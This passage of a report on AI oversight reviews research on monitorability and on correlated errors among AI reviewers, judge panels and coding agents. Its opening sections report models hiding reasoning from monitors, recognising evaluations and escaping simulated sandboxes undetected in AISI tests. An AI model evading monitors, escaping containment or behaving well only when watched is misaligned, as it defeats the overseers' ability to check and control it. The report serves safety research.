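Much of the evidence in such an assessment comes from monitoring, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

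Models now need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best on this measure was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

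AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A newer model from a developer that AISI doesn't name managed 32%, so the rate hasn't risen with every new model. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still finds monitoring useful but sees no sign that the upward trend will reverse by itself.

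AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can do this without planning to deceive, just as an honest driver slows down on seeing a police car. A good score on an honesty test, a clean audit and a monitor that raises no alarms would normally count as separate pieces of evidence. But if the model behaved well each time because it recognised a test, all three results depend on the assumption that it would behave the same way elsewhere, and more tests of the same sort would not make that assumption more reliable.

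## Do separately trained systems give the same answers?

A developer that suspects its own checks all rest on one assumption can ask another company's model for a second opinion. How different that opinion is likely to be depends on whether the two models learned different principles, started from different base models, or both. Researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time.

### One set of principles, six models

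*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same short principles for choosing between two chatbot replies. One principle favours the reply with more specific and professional language. Each model decided whether a principle applied to a pair of replies and, if so, which reply the principle favoured. When two models both thought a principle applied, they picked the same reply 72.2% of the time. A model that repeated the task matched its own earlier choice 80.5% of the time.

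The 72.2% agreement is only 22.2 points above the 50% that random picks would produce. But a model that gives a different answer on 19.5% of repeats would also disagree with other models fairly often by chance. That leaves roughly 8 points of disagreement for real differences in how the models interpret the principles. One weak model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. The other five agree about 75% of the time.

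Filtering out poor principles and having a model rewrite vague ones barely improved agreement between models, which was 73.0% afterward. A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. With the original principles, an AI judge that read the whole list reached the same verdict as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73.4% of the time.

These models applied the principles only as judges. Training six models on one constitution might make them agree more, or it might build each model's own reading of the constitution into its behaviour.

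### One model, two constitutions

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and trained one base model, Mistral-7B, on two constitutions of ten principles each. They inferred one constitution only from people's choices between replies, and it dealt largely with style. For the other, they also used people's written reasons for their choices and survey answers about how AI should behave, which added more about ethics and safety.

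The two models scored almost the same on standard tests, with 62.4% and 62.1% on a broad knowledge test and 42.3% and 42.7% on a test of social bias. The researchers then gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and labelled each reply with the themes they found in it.

| Theme in the reply | Broader constitution | Style-focused constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the request | 75% | 37% |
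| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

The choice of constitution seemed to make no difference on the standard tests, but it did matter for requests that the principles prohibited. However, the style-focused constitution gave safety little attention, so this experiment mostly measures the effect of leaving a subject out. Two constitutions that both covered safety, but for different reasons, might produce much more similar replies.

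### Different companies, conflicting principles

Finished models from different companies differ in both their principles and their base models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. An AI grader scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

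At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. For most values, the models differed by company. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict, so models would disagree far less often in ordinary use.

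The comparison can't separate the effect of a company's principles from the effects of its base model, data or training methods. A controlled comparison would require training each of several base models on each of several constitutions. Zhang's team did compare five OpenAI models covered by the same published specification, and these models also disagreed with one another on thousands of requests. In a sample of these cases, AI judges flagged at least one of the five as breaking or possibly breaking the specification 82% of the time, compared with 24% for randomly chosen requests.

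Three judge models from different companies often disagreed about whether the same responses complied with the specification, and any two of them agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. In one case where people could also reasonably disagree, the response set out a home-school science course that omitted evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate.

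### Choosing the same wrong answer

Factual questions allow a stricter test, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

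Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two average models, by 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm.

Some of these matches may come from undisclosed links between models or from errors in the answer key. Google's text-unicorn model and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models were trained separately. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because they would all be marked wrong for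 giving the same correct answer.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for mistakes in the answer key of a test where small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. About 5.5% of the key's answers looked suspect, but removing them hardly changed the error the models shared. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Errors from two attempts by the same model correlated at 0.91.

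The overlap also appears in more specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation comes from the task, because an event nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But this affects human forecasters too, so it can't easily explain such a large gap.

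Picking models from different families seems to reduce the overlap in their errors, but not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Across 15 open models, the probes' errors correlated at 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Errors in the models' written answers were correlated about as strongly, so the overlap isn't just due to phrasing. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

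### Measuring similarity apart from accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

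The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. A model that slightly favours option A and a model that slightly favours option B therefore don't count as opposites. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options,

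expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models agree on 75% of a set of four-option questions. If each assigns the correct option an average probability of 80%, the expected agreement is about 65% and CAPA is 0.28. If that probability is only 50%, the expected agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.63. The less accurate pair is more similar by this measure because more of its agreement must be on wrong answers.

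Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose strongly with accuracy. More capable models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend did not arise just because more capable models had only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

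The researchers also had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more like itself, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

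Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. Part of this bias probably has a simpler explanation. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim's team saw the same pattern when they marked models against another model's answers. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company as the judge.

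Similarity also affects how much a strong model can learn from a weak one's labels. Across 12 pairs of weak teachers and strong students and 15 tasks, students improved more on tasks where they were initially less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their teachers.

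To find out where the gains came from, the researchers trained another copy of each student on correct answers. On questions that this copy still got wrong but the weak teacher got right, the student trained by the teacher was right 42.2% of the time. This suggests that the student learned some new things from the teacher's labels, as well as getting better at using what it already knew. A teacher more similar to the student would have less new knowledge to pass on. These are still correlations, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

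### Answers with no key

Different models can give similar answers even when a question has many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. When the models had to write a metaphor about time, their answers clustered around the idea that time is a river.

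*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this proves. The original experiment compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above the 0.8 threshold that the first team had treated as convergence. Changing the prompt also reliably made the answers more varied. The re-evaluation does not settle whether models are unusually alike.

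*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted sentences in 120 web documents for their own purposes. The models ranked the same sentences by importance. In a typical document, each reader or model selected 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

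Much of this overlap comes from the sentences' position and length. Two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than position and length would predict, and the two models shared 2.8 more. That pair of models also agreed unusually closely. By the same measure, the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did.

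The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. The researchers used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's highlights. When they also sampled randomly from the choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the gap halved. All the models also had the same instruction, while the readers had none. When the researchers changed the purpose given in the instruction, a model kept only 39% of its usual agreement with itself. So models appear to agree more than people, but part of the reason is that they were all doing the same task. The researchers work at Glasp, a highlighting company, and report these problems themselves.

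Models can also agree with one another but differ from experts. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings were much closer to one another than to those of trained observers. However, the observers had watched videos of the lessons, while the models had only the text, so all the models were missing the same information.

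### Political opinions and actual votes

On political questions, how much models appear to agree depends on how the question is asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre, with no measurable difference between Chinese and Western models or between open and closed ones. The leading models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party.

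That score drops only slightly for small differences, because it squares the distance between answers on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "rather yes" would score 93.75% without ever giving the same answer.

The models looked much less alike when they had to vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official summaries. Grok voted yes on 3 of them and Mistral's model on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time and Grok 60.4%, though GPT-5.4's score may partly reflect knowledge of the results, since the votes took place between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages for 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so for only half.

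A yes-or-no vote shows small differences of opinion more clearly than a four-point scale does, which explains some of the contrast. Still, a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its vote, so similar general opinions were a poor guide to whether two models would make the same decision.

### Where the similarity comes from

Separately trained systems are most alike in their factual mistakes, stock phrases and broad opinions. They differ more when they have to choose between two good principles or commit to a decision. Shared training data, similar training methods and rising capability could each explain part of the similarity, and the three tend to occur together in real models.

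The best experimental evidence on shared data comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which first examined two families of open models at successive stages of training. Answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions by imitating examples. Later training on preferences and rewards made the answers only slightly more similar.

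They then tested whether that first stage creates the similarity. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write metaphors, using examples that included none of the five test topics. The model still produced certain images more often than others for those topics. Adding one example of its most common image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% of answers. A single example of an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, and the sandwich became common only after five to seven repetitions. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new tendency, but it strengthens an existing one far more easily.

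Base models showed these habits too, although their metaphors were varied when the prompt was plain. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, three base models from different developers most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge. For time, Llama's most common image was a river, while OLMo's and Qwen's was a thief. Recent base models may have been trained on many chatbot conversations, though, which could have taught them how an assistant answers. The experiments also covered only metaphors and small models. How often an image appeared in the pretraining text didn't by itself predict which image a model would use most often.

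Shared data would also explain why models agree on subjects their developers probably didn't train them for. Hardy and Kim compared models' ratings of lessons with how much pupils learned, and found that the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. They suspect that common pretraining causes much of the rest. But the remaining 85% also includes error from the difficulty of judging particular lessons and noise in the measures of learning, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of shared data.

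Training methods seem mainly to amplify shared mistakes. These mistakes rose more sharply with capability among models tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis by Goel's team suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more varied. Methods and principles explain more about where models diverge than where they agree. Bell's two models had the same pretraining but behaved differently on dangerous requests, and the models that Zhang's team tested differed mostly by company.

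Capability is the hardest to separate from the others. In the highlighting study, two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two human readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. The newer models were also more often large, closed systems, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe couldn't tell which difference caused the increase. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the same web pages, including more text written by other AI systems. The models' agreement with human readers rose at nearly the same rate, but it levelled off when it was about as high as the agreement between two readers.

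Company, accuracy and the other characteristics in Kim's analysis accounted for between 34% and 61% of the differences between pairs of models, depending on the dataset. But on Hugging Face, even two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. Shared pretraining data is the most plausible source of this overlap, but none of these experiments tested it directly by training otherwise identical models on different text.

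## How much does agreement between AI systems prove?

When two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On questions with a right answer, researchers can calculate how much weaker from how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap.

### Two reviewers and a false claim

Suppose two AI reviewers separately check the claims in a technical report and accept or reject each one. If both accept the same false claim, neither objects and the claim goes through. This is a false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often it happens, as a share of all false claims, from a standard result about correlated events:

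false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁ × p₂ is how often both would accept a false claim if their errors were unrelated. The rest of the formula adds the overlap that comes from correlation.

Each reviewer is assumed to be wrong 10% of the time, on true and false claims alike. The table compares errors that are unrelated, errors that always coincide, and errors with a correlation of 0.28, the average Gorbett and colleagues found in one of their tests.

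| Correlation | Both accept a given false claim | Both accept a given true claim | Share of jointly accepted claims that are false, if half of all claims are false | The same share, if nine in ten claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.28 | 3.5% | 83.5% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose half of all claims are false, and so are 10% of the claims that a single reviewer accepts. Among claims that a second reviewer also accepts, the false share falls to about 1% if the two reviewers' errors are unrelated and to 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.28. If the errors always coincide, it stays at 10%.

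The last column shows that judging agreement requires some idea of how many claims were false to begin with. Whatever that number is, one acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. A second acceptance multiplies them by 9 again if the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but only by about 2.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.28.

### What 15 models accepted together

Gorbett's team measured false agreement among 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a film review was favourable. The researchers read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to the answer "Yes" and from its internal activations, using a probe.

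The models tended to answer "Yes", so pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. This fell to 13.3% when the researchers made each model accept only as many claims as its probe did. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%, and this rate was lower almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Of the models' 13.3%, unrelated errors would produce 9.3 percentage points, and correlation accounted for the other 4.0. For the probes' 9.1%, the corresponding figures were 5.4 and 3.7.

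A developer will usually care more about the claims that pass review. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, even after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "Yes". On simple facts, the rate was below 3%. The 37% comes from the worst dataset, but the rate varies too much for a developer to assume it would be low for a new kind of claim.

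Choosing a reviewer from another model family helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by measuring their accuracy and shared errors on realistic data, not by family alone.

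That is good advice, but mixing families helped only a little here, partly because these probes were wrong nearly a fifth of the time. At a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.28, the two parts of the formula are about equal. At a 1% error rate, the correlation part is 28 times as large as the other. Lowering the correlation therefore matters much more for accurate reviewers, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models' errors overlap most.

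### A claim and its opposite

The formula requires error rates, so someone has to know which claims are false. Gorbett's team also found a way to detect some false agreements without an answer key. They pair a claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two claims separately. Exactly one of the claims is true, so if two models each accept both, they have both accepted the same false claim.

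Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call these shared flips, and they look the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair that both models had judged correctly would turn it into a shared flip without changing any verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove from this that the number of shared flips can't be worked out from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions, so collecting more of those verdicts doesn't help.

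The check works better with some reviewers than with others. After the correction for leaning towards "Yes", it caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For one type of probe, on questions about a passage, it caught only 5% of the false agreements, and 73% were shared flips. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which made their answers more consistent but left many wrong. This complicates oversight, because a developer would normally want a reviewer that gives consistent answers.

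The check gives a minimum number of errors that two reviewers share, but it doesn't identify the rest. To find those, the researchers ranked the claims that both probes accepted by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. With one type of probe, about 23% of the lowest-ranked tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the jointly accepted claims. A detector that used both models' activations did no better than one that used a single model's, and a more accurate truth probe outperformed both. Improving one reviewer may therefore expose more shared errors than studying two together.

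All these models judged fixed claims with a single word and no written reasoning. Two models might share more errors when one reviews something the other has written, as is normal in oversight. A developer would also have to generate the opposite claims, and if both claims in a badly written pair were true, a model that judged both correctly would be marked as making an error.

### Condorcet's jury

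A developer could also ask nine models and take a vote. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem, whose original version the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, every voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, a majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

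Voters who are kept apart aren't necessarily independent. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and one convincing liar among the witnesses can fool them all. The encyclopedia calls such influences common causes, and counts shared evidence, concepts and methods among them. Running two models on separate computers doesn't remove the common causes in their training.

One way to repair the theorem is to treat the common causes as fixed. Once we know that the witness is lying, we learn nothing new about the other jurors from one juror's mistake, so their errors can be independent again. But each juror is then also more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a version in which voters are competent on most questions but not all. Larger groups still do better than small ones but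 never become infallible.

For example, suppose that what a set of models learned in training points to the right answer on 90% of questions and is misleading on the other 10%. Each model is right 80% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second. A single model is then right on 74% of all questions and a majority of nine on 88%, but no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. On the misleading questions, voting lowers accuracy from 20% for a single model to 2% for the majority of nine.

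### Nine judges and about two votes

Statisticians who design surveys have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0, nine voters count as nine. If it is 1, they count as one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have about 2.6 effective votes.

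The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of 1,000 questions, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice. But the errors of judges from different companies were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same company, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini.

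Cleverer ways of counting the votes barely helped. Giving accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation and lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini from the panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than the unanimity suggested. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

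The formula behind the 2.18 figure describes how precisely an average can be estimated, and a majority vote isn't an average, so 2.18 isn't a literal count of voters. Kohli also chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree. If nine models settle on a reasonable reading that 40 of the 100 people shared, all nine count as wrong together. This can't fully explain the low number, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. In a test of choosing the better of two replies, where the correct choices were fixed in advance, it had 1.99.

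### Asking one model many times

The simplest way to check for agreement is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 such answers, which members of a graduate computing class had collected by asking models each question 50 times. Models were right more often when their repeated answers agreed, but the link was weak.

On 77% of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and those consistent answers were wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent on only 62% of questions, and its consistent answers were wrong in 36% of cases. The larger model was more consistent, but its consistent answers were wrong more often.

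The models in this comparison date from 2025 and were not told to reason step by step. In a separate comparison, that instruction reduced the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini's consistent answers from 39% to 28%. So step-by-step reasoning can make one model's agreement with itself more trustworthy, even though it made different judges' errors more alike in Kohli's panel.

### Programs that fail together

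Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In a method called N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The engineers' estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of that assumption. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time.

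Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher didn't cause the shared failures.

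Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and said that their result might not apply to other programs.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the same specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated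 the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, across every possible group, compared with 387 times for a single program. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half the total. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average, so voting helped much less against ordinary faults. It protects well against a mistake that only one program makes, but hardly at all against the mistake with the circle.

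Correlation is hardest to rule out where failures must be extremely rare. Suppose each of two safety checks misses one dangerous system in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both checks miss the same system only once in 100 million cases. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to about one in a million, a hundred times as often, but a developer would need millions of realistic test cases to notice. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that, for software on which lives depend, experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace them.

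### When the reviewers disagree

If two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them must be wrong, no matter how correlated their errors are. How much their agreement proves does depend on that correlation, which the developer usually doesn't know. When reviewers disagree, the developer knows which question to investigate, though not which reviewer is wrong.

Knight and Leveson describe two systems built on this principle. The Airbus A310 airliner used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe response to disagreement. An AI agent could similarly pause and ask a person,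 if pausing is safe.

In the earlier example of two reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.28 means that they disagree about 13% of claims. A person who checks only those claims will find 65% of each reviewer's errors. That share would be 90% if the errors were unrelated and zero if they always coincided. In Gorbett and colleagues' results, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted, compared with 65% in the example.

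Larger panels disagree more often, which exposes more errors but creates more work. A person who checked every sentence pair on which Kohli's nine judges disagreed would have read 681 of the 1,000 pairs and caught about 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes. They would have missed the other 29 because the judges were unanimous on those pairs.

When a question has more than two possible answers, reviewers can disagree and all be wrong. Kohli's judges were all wrong on 51 pairs, but they disagreed on 22 of them, so a person checking disagreements would still have reviewed those 22. On questions of value, two systems can disagree without either having made a factual mistake.

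## Do different moral principles lead to the same conduct?

Two AI systems can agree on every fact of a case and still act differently because their developers gave them different moral principles. Models from different companies already favour different values when two reasonable values conflict. But those models follow their principles imperfectly, so their differences don't show whether systems that followed their principles well would still act differently.

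### One hospital, three systems

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three AI systems to manage its patient records. The first does whatever it expects to produce the most wellbeing, the second follows the hospital's written rules, and the third uses people's information only in ways they have agreed to. A patient asks the hospital to send her test results to a new doctor. All three systems would send them, the first because doing so improves her care, the second because the rules allow it, and the third because she has agreed to it.

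Then, one Saturday night, a dangerous infection appears in the city. A research team asks for the records of 40,000 patients. All three systems estimate that releasing the records immediately would help the team find the source two days sooner and save about 200 lives. The rules require approval from a privacy board that doesn't meet until Monday, and nobody has asked the patients for consent.

| System | Patient's request | Research team's request |
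|---|---|---|
| Welfare-maximising | Sends the results | Releases all the records that night |
| Rule-following | Sends the results | Waits for the board |
| Consent-based | Sends the results | Messages the patients and releases the records of those who agree |

Different hospital policies would bring the systems to the same decision, but more information wouldn't, because they already agree on the facts. If the rules had an exception for emergencies, the rule-following system would release the records too, and if patients had agreed to emergency research when they registered, so would the consent-based one. Hospitals write their rules and consent forms partly to protect patients' welfare, so the three principles usually recommend the same thing. They recommend different things in cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

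The welfare-maximising system might also hold back if it judged general policies instead of single acts. It could ask what would happen if every hospital's system released records whenever it believed there was an emergency. Suppose there are 50 false alarms for each real emergency, and each false alarm scares enough patients away from hospitals to cause five deaths. The policy would then cause 250 deaths for every 200 lives it saved, so waiting for the board would be better. With only 20 false alarms, it would cause 100 deaths for every 200 lives saved, and releasing the records would be better. Whether the welfare-maximising and rule-following systems agree can therefore depend on the ratio of false alarms to real emergencies, which neither system knows.

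### Parfit's mountain

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that rival moral theories agree on general policies. *What We Could Rationally Will* (Parfit, 2004), from lectures he gave in 2002, starts with a formula based on Kant, under which people should act on the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. To apply it, each person imagines being able to choose principles for the whole world, knowing how the choice would affect her.

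Parfit imagines a person, Blue, who would die young, along with the people she loves, if everyone accepted the principles that make things go best. But those principles would save several million other people from dying young. Parfit argues that Blue could rationally choose them, though she wouldn't have to, even if she cared about each stranger only a millionth as much as about herself. Principles that made things go much worse would also have victims, who would have both personal and impartial reasons to reject them. So the only principles that everyone could rationally choose are the ones that make things go best, or close to it. Parfit thus started from Kantian ideas and arrived at rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if the rules with the best results would permit it.

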